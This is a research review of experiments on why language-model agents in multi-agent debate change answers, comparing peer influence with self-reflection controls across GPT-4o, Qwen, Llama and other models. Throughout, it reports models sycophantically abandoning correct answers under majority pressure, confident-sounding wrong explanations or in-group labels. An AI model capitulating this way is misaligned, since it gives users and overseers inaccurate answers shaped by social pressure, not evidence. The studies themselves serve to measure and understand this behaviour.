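In the concert problem, an agent that has answered 40 can check that 20% more than 40 is 48, as the problem says. It can also check its peer's answer, 38.4, and find that 20% more than that is about 46. If the agent abandons 40 merely because an equally accurate peer disagrees, it discards evidence that 40 is right. A defender of the equal weight view could answer that this check is new evidence, which the agent should use, and that the view concerns what to believe before anyone has checked. The two camps would then give nearly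 the same advice on arithmetic problems, because an agent can usually check again. Their advice would differ when it can't, as when the answer depends on an obscure date that each agent either remembers or doesn't.

Whether an agent should change its answer without hearing an argument depends on what it could check for itself and how strong the evidence from its peers' agreement is. Agents that never yielded without an argument would ignore good evidence, while always following the majority would lead them to count copies of one mistake as independent evidence.

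### A plausible false proof and an unnecessary apology

An agent that gives up a right answer after reading a convincing but invalid proof has made a mistake, but it hasn't been sycophantic if the proof persuaded it and it would have accepted the same proof from anyone. Yao and colleagues describe a sycophantic debater as one that drops a right answer to match a wrong one. That description would include this agent too, because it is based on the outcome. Telling this agent to be more stubborn might make it reject valid proofs as well, whereas teaching it to check each step would address the actual fault.

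The opposite mistake is to read an apology as a sign of capitulation. Suppose a peer points out the right number of rubies, and the agent redoes the subtraction, finds its slip and writes, "I apologise for the confusion, you are absolutely right." The agent changed its answer for a sound reason, and the apology is a habit of phrasing. Another agent might capitulate and then write a tidy derivation of the answer it had already accepted.

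### Four tests of a switch

Since neither the outcome nor the wording reveals the cause, experimenters have to change the conditions and see whether the switch still happens. They can remove the peers, remove the peers' reasons, have the peers back another answer with equal skill, or ask the agent again in private. If only one cause were at work, the results would look roughly like this:

| Cause of the switch | No peers | Peers' answers without reasons | Peers argue as well for another answer | Asked in private |
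|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Still changes | Still changes | Changes regardless of what they back | Could give any answer |
| Capitulation | Keeps first answer | Changes | Follows them | May return to first answer |
| Deference | Keeps first answer | Changes | Follows them | Keeps new answer |
| Bad argument | Keeps first answer | Keeps first answer | Follows them if equally convinced | Keeps new answer |
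| Sound argument | Keeps first answer | Keeps first answer | Resists if it can spot the flaw | Keeps new answer |

In the self-reflection control, an experimenter asks the agent to reconsider without showing it anyone else's answer. If agents change their answers as often without peers as with them, the peers were not needed. The control compares rates and cannot show why a particular answer changed, because an agent that changes its answer in both conditions may have had a different cause each time. The wording also matters, because a request to reconsider hints that something is wrong. Hao and colleagues found that it produced nearly twice as many changes as a neutral request to answer again.

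Showing the agent its peers' answers without their reasons helps separate persuasion from capitulation and deference. If the agent still switches, it didn't need the arguments. It may not have yielded blindly, though, because seeing "595" may have prompted it to recheck its subtraction and find the error itself. If it switches only when it sees the reasons, their length or confident tone may have swayed it rather than their logic.

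To see whether an agent follows arguments or merely follows its peers, the experimenter can have the same peers argue for another answer with equal skill. An agent that accepts the right answer and a wrong one at the same rate is not telling them apart. Equal skill is difficult to ensure because a false answer is often harder to argue for, so the agent may resist it only because the argument is worse. The alternative must also be about as plausible as the original, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models hardly ever followed a group to an answer far from their own. An agent may also resist because it has worked out the answer for itself, as GPT-5 may have done with the basketball question.

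Capitulation and deference look alike when the peers are wrong, because an agent that reasonably trusts its peers will also adopt their wrong answer. An experimenter can tell the two apart by weakening the peers' agreement as evidence, for instance by telling the agent that the peers copied from each other or are right only half the time. An agent that defers because it treats answers as evidence should then yield less, while one that capitulates to disagreement itself should yield as much as before. Deutsch and Gerard similarly predicted that doubts about others' judgement would weaken informational influence on people, but they had no data on it.

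Asking in private means repeating the question to the agent and hiding its reply from the group. If the agent goes back to its first answer, it only agreed publicly, much like compliance in Kelman's sense. If it keeps the new answer, it may have changed its mind out of deference, or because of a bad argument or a sound one. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite mismatch in agents that gave a false answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in the discussion.

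Huang and colleagues' private question has a problem that Kelman's questionnaires did not, because the agent still had recent messages from the discussion in its context when it answered. It might have repeated what the group had been saying instead of giving its own view. The prompt asked for an answer based on both the agent's knowledge and the discussion. Deleting the discussion would not solve the problem, because the agent would then tend to give the model's original answer even if a sound argument had convinced it otherwise.

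## How many switches are caused by the other agents

In the second round of a debate, an agent reads its peers' answers and also gets another attempt at the question, so either could cause it to switch. Some agents would have switched on the second attempt alone. The self-reflection control, which leaves out the peers' answers, gives an estimate of how many.

Hao and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o's answers to 198 graduate-level science questions vary without input from other agents. When they put the same question to fresh copies, 22.4% of pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed the model an earlier answer and told it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. Asking it to "reconsider" instead raised that to 16.7%.

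### What models do when asked to think again

Researchers call it "intrinsic self-correction" when a model revises its answer without outside input, and early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models review their own answers and then answer again. GPT-4's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one.

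Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

Newer models often improve on a second attempt, but this depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and none of its right answers became wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These changes affected about a quarter of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

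Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on maths word problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on the maths problems, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though revising made 19% of its correct answers wrong. Its starting score is suspiciously low, so some of the gain may only make up for a poor first prompt, a problem Huang and colleagues had already found in other apparent cases of self-correction.

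A second attempt can therefore raise or lower accuracy a lot, and researchers have to measure its effect for the model and questions in each debate.

### Five copies of GPT-4o, with and without peers

In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. They disagreed on 1,048. Eight of these had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

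Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations, all starting from its first answer:

- In self-reflection, it saw the question and its own answer, and the prompt asked it to reconsider.
- In the answers-only condition, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw the peers' answers and their reasoning.

The prompts included the agent's own earlier answer but not its reasoning. In the full-reasoning condition, the agent saw four explanations by other agents but not its own, which may have made it more likely to switch.

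Agents switched answers in 37.0% of cases with no peers, 46.8% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after also seeing their reasoning. Someone who ran only the full debate would have seen about half the agents switch and probably attributed every switch to the discussion. These rates are for contested questions, on which GPT-4o's answers already varied. Agents would switch less often on questions where all five copies agreed.

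Agents switched in 2,436 cases after seeing the other agents' answers and in 1,923 cases alone, so seeing those answers caused at least 513 switches, about a fifth of those in the answers-only condition. The true number may be higher, because seeing other agents' answers can also prevent a switch. In 581 cases, an agent that switched when alone kept its answer when it could see the others', perhaps because some of them agreed with it.

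Hao and colleagues count a switch as strict conformity when an agent keeps its answer in self-reflection but adopts a peer's answer in the answers-only condition. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases (29.3%) where agents kept their answer in self-reflection. In another 487 cases, agents kept their answer when they saw only the peers' answers but changed it when they saw the peers' reasoning.

This count relies on a single control conversation, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of changing its answer whenever anyone asks, whatever its peers think. It will keep its answer in the control and then switch in front of its peers 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). If it switches to a peer's answer, the count will wrongly attribute the switch to its peers. But an agent that switches in the control is never counted as following its peers, even if they did sway it in the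 debate.

The switches went in every direction:

| When the agent switched | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no peers | 727 | 452 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 | 960 |
| Only after seeing peers' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 | 487 |

The switches with no peers had the best ratio of corrections to new errors, possibly because an agent with an unusual answer tends to return to the model's usual answer on a second attempt, and the usual answer is more often right. Agents that switched only after reading the reasoning lost slightly more right answers than they gained, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

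### Whether there was a right answer to adopt

In the 3,277 cases where agents had held firm alone, 1,466 of their answers were right and 1,811 were wrong. After seeing their peers' answers, they replaced 295 (20.1%) of the right answers with a peer's wrong one, and 349 (19.3%) of the wrong answers with a peer's right one. Because these rates are so similar, it looks as if the agents couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

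But agents with wrong answers had fewer chances to switch to the right answer than agents with right answers had to switch to a wrong one. The sample included only questions on which the five copies disagreed, so an agent with the right answer always had at least one peer with a wrong one. In 891 of the 1,811 cases where an agent had a wrong answer, none of its peers had the right one. In the remaining 920, agents adopted the right answer 38% of the time.

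Comparing 38% with 20% is too generous to the agents, because right answers also had more supporters. In 52% of the cases where the agent was right, three of its four peers agreed with it. The same was true of only 29% of the 920 cases where it was wrong and a peer was right. Agents with more support switch less often, whether or not they are right, so the fair comparison is between agents with equal support. These are the rates after seeing only the peers' answers:

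| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Right answers given up for a peer's wrong one | Wrong answers replaced by a peer's right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 22% | 34% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% |

To turn each column into a single number, Hao and colleagues averaged its rows with the same weights:

$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k h_k, \qquad B = \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k b_k.$$

Here $k$ is the number of peers who shared the agent's answer, $h_k$ and $b_k$ are the harmful and beneficial rates in the row for $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of all 2,386 cases with $k$ such peers. The weights are 11.6%, 19.2%, 25.8% and 43.5%.

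The beneficial rate is 33.1% and the harmful rate is 24.4%, a difference of almost 9 points (95% interval 4 to 13). The difference measures discrimination, since it compares how readily agents yield when a peer is right with how readily they yield when the peers who disagree are wrong. GPT-4o showed some discrimination, but it still gave up about a quarter of its right answers.

When agents saw their peers' reasoning, the rate of beneficial switches rose to 40.4% and the rate of harmful switches to 32.1%, a difference of about 8 points. The reasoning made agents more willing to switch to both better and worse answers, but any effect on their ability to tell the two apart was too small for this experiment to detect.

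Agents in the answers-only condition saw no arguments, so judging arguments can't explain the 9 points there. Agents may have reworked the problem using a peer's answer as a hint, or they may have held their wrong answers less firmly to begin with.

Agents did worse when no peer shared their answer. When these lone agents could read their peers' reasoning, they switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 96% of the time, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one 76% of the time. The second figure excludes switches from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how often lone agents gave up wrong answers. Still, lone agents with the right answer almost never kept it, and they are the ones the other agents most need to listen to.

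### Better individuals, but the same vote

Seeing their peers' responses made individual agents more accurate. On the contested questions, their average accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after self-reflection, then to 44.5% after they saw their peers' answers and 45.9% after they saw the reasoning too. More than half of the improvement therefore came from self-reflection, before the agents saw their peers' answers.

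A debate's result is the group's vote, though, and the vote did not gain from the discussion. These figures cover all 4,900 questions:

| Method | Accuracy of the vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

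Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine what a run costs. The full debate used 57% more of them than self-reflection and reached the same accuracy. The group's answer was right after debate but wrong after self-reflection on 107 questions, and the reverse was true on another 107.

Debate can raise the agents' average accuracy without making the majority vote more accurate if the agents who switch mostly join existing majorities. Suppose five agents split three to two on each of ten questions, and the majority is right on six questions and the minority on the other four. The agents' average accuracy is 52%. If every dissenter joins the majority, the average rises to 60%, but the vote is still right on only six questions.

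The 95% interval for the difference between the two votes runs from 0.59 points in favour of self-reflection to 0.59 in favour of debate. Only about a fifth of the questions were contested, so on those questions alone, a gain or loss of nearly 3 points from debate would fit the data. The agents also read each other's work only once, so the experiment doesn't show what further rounds would have done.

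### The same test on other models and questions

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, and tested GPT-4o on three more sets of questions. The next table covers the cases in which an agent kept its answer when alone and then adopted a peer's answer. The last column gives beneficial switches as a share of all beneficial and harmful switches, so 50% means the two kinds were equally common.

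| Model and questions | Beneficial | Harmful | Beneficial share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 349 | 295 | 54% (51–58) |
| GPT-4o, GPQA-Diamond | 40 | 26 | 61% (48–74) |
| GPT-4o, BBEH | 53 | 42 | 56% (46–65) |
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 47 | 45 | 51% (42–61) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MMLU-Pro | 40 | 39 | 51% (38–63) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 16 | 11 | 59% (39–80) |
| Qwen3-Plus, MMLU-Pro | 39 | 37 | 51% (38–65) |
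| Qwen3-Plus, GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 6 | 67% (47–86) |

Beneficial switches outnumber harmful ones in every row, but only the first row's interval excludes an even split. The counts also aren't adjusted for how often a right answer was available, so they can't show how well the models judged their peers.

The models differed widely in how often they changed their answers alone. On contested MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched in 12% of cases during self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus in 74%. Qwen3-Plus switched in only 48% of cases when it could see its peers' answers, so on balance peers made it steadier. An experiment without the self-reflection control would have missed this effect.

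Copies of Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagree much less often than copies of GPT-4o, so their debates have few disagreements to resolve. The five copies of Qwen3-Plus were divided on 337 of the 4,900 questions and those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 141, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o.

### Ten small models and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna tested larger teams of smaller models. They used three models with seven to eight billion weights each, and each team consisted of ten copies of one model. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading answers and shortened reasoning from the other nine. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and from five hard subjects in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test.

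One control group revised its answers without peers. Another received reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone could change the results. In every condition, the team's most common answer counted as its final answer.

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
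| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in every row and used two to three times as many tokens. All rows but the first come from 100 questions run three times, with margins of error of about five points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In the first row, which covers 1,017 questions, Qwen did better after reading coherent reasoning about unrelated maths problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving. The unrelated reasoning may have helped by serving as an example.

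Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is the strongest evidence that peers can make a model's answers worse. In 100 of Ministral's 300 attempts, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not. In 96 of those 100, at least one copy in the debate had started with the right answer. In 56, most of the copies had, so a majority vote before the debate would have kept it.

Some of the apparent harm from peers came from a limit on reply length. The first version of the MMLU-Hard test limited each reply to 350 tokens, and by the last round of debate 82% of Ministral's replies reached the limit before stating an answer. Raising the limit shrank the gap between debate and self-correction from 26 points to 3. Replies without a usable answer were rare on GSM-Hard, so this doesn't explain the collapse there.

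### Three measures that need a control

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's poor showing on conformity, but the three measures behind this claim look different beside the control groups.

The *vulnerability rate* is the share of right answers that agents lose from one round to the next. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, it was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with unrelated text. Most of Qwen's losses in debate therefore come from ordinary instability rather than the influence of peers. Ministral's rate in debate on the same problems was 70%.

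*Modal adoption*, which the paper calls the modal sycophancy rate, is the share of agents whose answer matches the most common peer answer from the previous round. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The paper describes this as agents abandoning their own reasoning, but the tables for its extra experiments show that the rate there includes agents that already held the majority's answer. In a test of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, modal adoption was 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answer.

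Copies of one model often agree even when they work alone. In self-correction on GSM-Hard, an average of 73.0% of Qwen's copies shared the team's most common answer, almost the same as the 73.4% modal adoption in debate. The growth in agreement is better evidence of influence than modal adoption. On the same problems, 83.5% of Qwen's copies shared the most common answer after debate, 10 points more than after self-correction.

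The *oracle gap* is the difference between how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the team's vote is right. Ministral's gap on GSM-Hard was 32 points. According to the paper, such gaps mean that the team had the knowledge but discarded it. But on MMLU-Hard, all three models had a larger gap when agents self-corrected without peers than when they debated. Llama's gap was 42 points in self-correction and 24 in debate.

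Luck explains part of this. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, even though none of them knew the answer. Agents that work alone spread their answers more widely than agents that debate, so one of them is more likely to hit the right option. Debate narrows the gap partly by removing lucky guesses.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

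In both studies, the group's vote was no better after agents read their peers' work than after they revised privately. Debate and private revision did equally well for GPT-4o, but debate was often worse for the small models. Agents in both studies also changed many answers without seeing their peers' work.

*The Cost of Consensus* includes one result that favours debate. Qwen3-8B teams scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debating and 87% after self-correction. On GSM-Hard, they scored 72.0% after debating and 73.6% after self-correction. Each set had 100 questions, so neither difference means much.

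Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a third comparison with matched controls, using three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Debate added about one point over a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama it added half a point, which could be chance. Debate clearly beat private reflection only for Llama, because Llama's accuracy fell when its copies revised alone.

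The clearer effect was on how often all three copies agreed on a wrong answer. This happened on 3 to 7 percentage points more questions after debate than after reflection. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' correctness. If they make mistakes independently, $\rho$ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and they count as one. After twelve rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, and copies that reflected alone as 1.70 to 2.10. Someone who sees three debaters agree has little more to go on than one opinion.

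*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that other agents do cause corrections. In 6,925 debates between three copies of a model, debate overturned a right majority 251 times and corrected the first vote 804 times. That comparison has no control for private revision, so some of the corrections might have happened without peers. But in a follow-up using models in reasoning mode, where all the methods started from the same first answers, private revision ended with fewer right answers than debate.

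Li and colleagues also found that how often a model switches answers is a poor guide to whether switching helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, about 71% and 73%, but debate overturned a correct majority in 2% of the cases where Sonnet had one and in more than 8% of the cases where Llama did.

These studies disagree partly because their models differ in how well they revise alone. GPT-4o improved, so debate had little to add, while Batra and colleagues' Llama got worse, which made debate look better by comparison. The models also differ in whether they reason at length before answering. GPT-4o and the three small models in *The Cost of Consensus* do not, while the models in the follow-up by Li and colleagues do. Reasoning models may benefit more from their peers' work, but the mixed results for Qwen3-8B are a reason not to assume this.

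## What moves an agent to switch: numbers, reasons or the speaker

A peer's message to an agent contains the peer's answer, usually the reasons for it, and often the peer's identity. The agent also sees other messages that support or contradict it. Experimenters can vary each of these factors separately, while keeping the question the same, to see which makes an agent switch answers.

### How many peers agree

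To test the effect of numbers, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and kept it after reconsidering alone. They then showed the agent answers from four peers they had constructed, without any reasoning, and varied how many of the answers were right.

| Right peers among four | Agents that ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
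| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and the rows differed only in the fourth peer's answer. Accuracy was 8 points higher when the fourth peer was right, and a second right peer added another 47 points. An agent that always chose the most common answer among its peers would produce much the same pattern, with hardly any right answers in the first two rows and nearly all right in the last.

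This makes it hard for a lone agent with the right answer to win a majority. In a group of five, it needs two others to join it. If each of the other four switched to its answer 14% of the time, independently, at least two would do so in about one debate in ten, even if the lone agent never changed its own answer. In the main experiment, lone agents with the right answer usually abandoned it.

Numbers matter much less when the question is not in dispute. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o had answered correctly and showed it three anonymous peers backing one wrong answer and a fourth backing the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5% of cases, and Qwen3-Plus, given the same cases, did so in 3%. On the contested questions of the main experiment, GPT-4o agents with one supporter gave up right answers far more often. The number of peers on each side seems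 to matter mainly when the model's own answer is shaky.

One supporter can also matter more than several opponents. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, along with arguments from four other models. When all four argued for a wrong answer, Llama switched to it on 80% of questions. When one of them argued for the right answer instead, Llama switched on 13%. These percentages come from the model's internal activity just before it gives an answer letter, so they show which answer it leans towards, not what it would write after some thought.

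### What reasons the peers give

To test the effect of reasons, Hao and colleagues told an agent that its previous answer had been the right one and showed it a single peer who backed a fixed wrong answer. The peer gave the answer alone, or called it correct, or added text that solved nothing (for example, that the option "fits the overall context of the question"), or gave a plausible but wrong explanation. These are the shares of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer:

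| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models followed the plausible explanation most often. Compared with a bare claim, empty text made GPT-4o switch more often and DeepSeek less often, and made no difference for Qwen. The effect on GPT-4o may depend on the wording. In two further versions of the test, empty text added only about 2 points, while a plausible explanation added another 12 in one version and 22 in the other.

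These rates don't represent ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of dropping a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. In 193 of the 500 cases, the peer's wrong answer was also GPT-4o's own first answer, whatever the prompt said about its previous answer. The selection also makes the other two models look better, because the questions were picked for GPT-4o's weaknesses and not for theirs.

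The explanations were about 100 tokens longer than the empty text, which may account for some of their effect. Length can't explain all of it, since DeepSeek yielded less to the empty text than to the much shorter claim. A model that follows a plausible wrong explanation has probably been persuaded by its content rather than simply capitulating. But the experiment included no sound explanations, so it can't show whether a good argument would have been more persuasive than a bad one.

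### Who is speaking, and in what form

A label can change how an agent treats an answer even if it carries no information about who is right. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. Labeling the peers as members of the model's own group raised this rate to 16.7%, and labeling them as members of another group lowered it to 7.6%.

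Those averages cover three kinds of group: AI systems and humans, different model families, and arbitrary teams called Blue and Green. The arbitrary teams produced the greatest distrust. A model on the Blue team followed a wrong Green majority only 4.2% of the time.

Distrust of outsiders looks like an improvement here because the majority was always wrong, but it could just as easily make a model ignore outsiders who are right. Soffer and colleagues tested a model against a wrong majority from its own group, with one correct peer from the other group. The model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than before. A correct peer from the model's own group did not change how often the model followed that majority. One correct peer helped less here than in the Llama experiment, though the majority here was larger.

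Asking the models to reason step by step halved the unlabelled rate, to 6.7%, and made most of the group effects small enough that they could have been due to chance.

In an ordinary peer debate, the labels separate "your previous answer" from "other agents' answers". Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured what these labels do when an agent and its one peer disagree. They subtracted how often the agent kept its own answer from how often it took the peer's, and described the gap with a simple model:

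$$\text{gap} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total belief}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, and $w$ is the weight it gives an answer because of who gave it. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, agents took the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19%, a gap of 0.608. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the two answers, the gap fell to 0.024.

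Agents that picked at random would also show a gap near zero, so such a gap does not mean that the agents had started to judge well. The gap disappears because an agent that can't tell which answer is its own can't favour either source, and between copies of one model the difference in belief averages out to zero. The better sign of good judgment is that this model's harmful switches fell by 64% and its beneficial ones by only 15%. Accuracy, however, stayed largely unchanged across the models and question sets that Choi and colleagues compared.

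How the opposing argument is presented also affects whether a model switches. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) presented the same argument in two ways. Either a user sent it as a rebuttal to the model's answer, or the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. Across eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, the models chose the opposing answer 56% of the time when it came as a rebuttal and 44% of the time when they saw both side by side. Only GPT-4o mini chose it more often side by side.

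Models also seem more likely to accept an argument that looks like their own. Chat models receive each message with a tag marking it as the user's or the model's. When Kumarappan and Mujoo put three other models' arguments into a user's message, Llama switched to the wrong answer on 76% of questions. It switched on 98% when they put the same arguments into messages tagged as Llama's own.

The same trust can keep an agent from changing its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from an invented second model and asked again. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the figures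 were 39.2% and 85.0%.

On a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that wrong answer 75% of the time, so it was not just repeating the answer attributed to it.

Qwen's agents could also see their own earlier answers, but still followed their peers 80% of the time. Their peers gave reasons and Gemma's adviser did not, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and questions also differed. Seeing its own earlier answer makes an agent somewhat less likely to switch, but a debate can easily overcome that effect.

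### How sure the agent was

An agent that weighs evidence sensibly should be harder to move when it is confident. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability $c$, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the only other option. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the agent's own answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{adviser's answer})} = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{(1-c)\,a}.$$

When the agent's confidence in its own answer, $c$, is greater than the adviser's reliability, $a$, the agent's answer is more likely to be right, so it should switch only if $a$ is greater than $c$.

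Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma how accurate the adviser was, which makes the comparison possible. With its earlier answer hidden, Gemma was more likely than not to switch until its confidence passed these levels:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which Gemma should keep its answer | Confidence above which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

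An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is guessing, and Gemma should have ignored it. Gemma did switch less often when the adviser was less accurate and when it was more confident in its own answer, so some of its switching was sensible. The rest looks like giving in simply because the adviser disagreed. Averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as the evidence warranted, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

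Confidence protects some models against pressure more than others. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, measured confidence as the probability a model gave the right answer minus the probability it gave a particular wrong one, before anyone applied pressure. InternLM3-8B almost never gave in once this margin passed 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B still gave in to a user about 20% of the time at a margin of 0.8. Qwen2.5-7B gave in to a forceful group more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain.

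Zhang and Chen explain yielding as a contest between two signals. If $L$ is the raw score a model gives an answer, then

$$S = L_{\text{pressure}}(\text{wrong}) - L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{wrong}), \qquad I = L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{right}) - L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{wrong}).$$

$S$ is how much social pressure raises the wrong answer's score, and $I$ is how far the right answer's score was ahead before the pressure. A straight line on a plot of $S$ against $I$ separated yielding from resistance in 73% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. If pressure doesn't change the right answer's score, the wrong answer overtakes it exactly when $S$ is greater than $I$. In that case, the line only restates that the model picks the higher-scoring answer, and doesn't explain why pressure raised the wrong answer's score.

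In the debates run by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence did little to help predict what it would do. It reported an average confidence of 99.5% when it was right and 97.2% when it was wrong. The researchers tried to predict which right answers agents would give up, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on how the peers had split scored 0.79, while those based on confidence and the other information that left out the peers scored 0.48.

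### Whether approval training is the cause

The usual explanation for why models yield is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them on human approval. Zhang and Chen accept this explanation but add that models also learn conformity from human writing, and that RLHF then amplifies it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the explanation on base models, which have learned only to predict text and have had no approval training. They compared base and chat versions of models from four families under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model yielded at least as much as the chat model. The difference was clearest for Qwen when arguments were placed in its own earlier messages, where the base version yielded on 92% of questions and the chat version on 38%. They conclude that the weakness comes from the original training on text and that later training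 partly repairs it.

The result shows that a model can yield without approval training. It is weaker evidence about why chat models yield, and approval training may still contribute. A base model continues documents, and after a statement that three sources agree on answer A, A is a likely next word whether or not it is true. A chat model might give the same answer from a trained habit of agreeing. The chat versions had been through more than one kind of training, so one part could have made them more agreeable while another made them better at sticking to facts. The models were also small and had to answer immediately with a letter.

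### Good arguments and good-looking ones

Kim and Khashabi provide the most direct comparison between an argument's quality and its presentation, because they challenged both right and wrong answers. When a model was wrong, the challenge always backed the right answer. The last column shows discrimination, the difference between the two rates.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
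|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 |
| Rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 |

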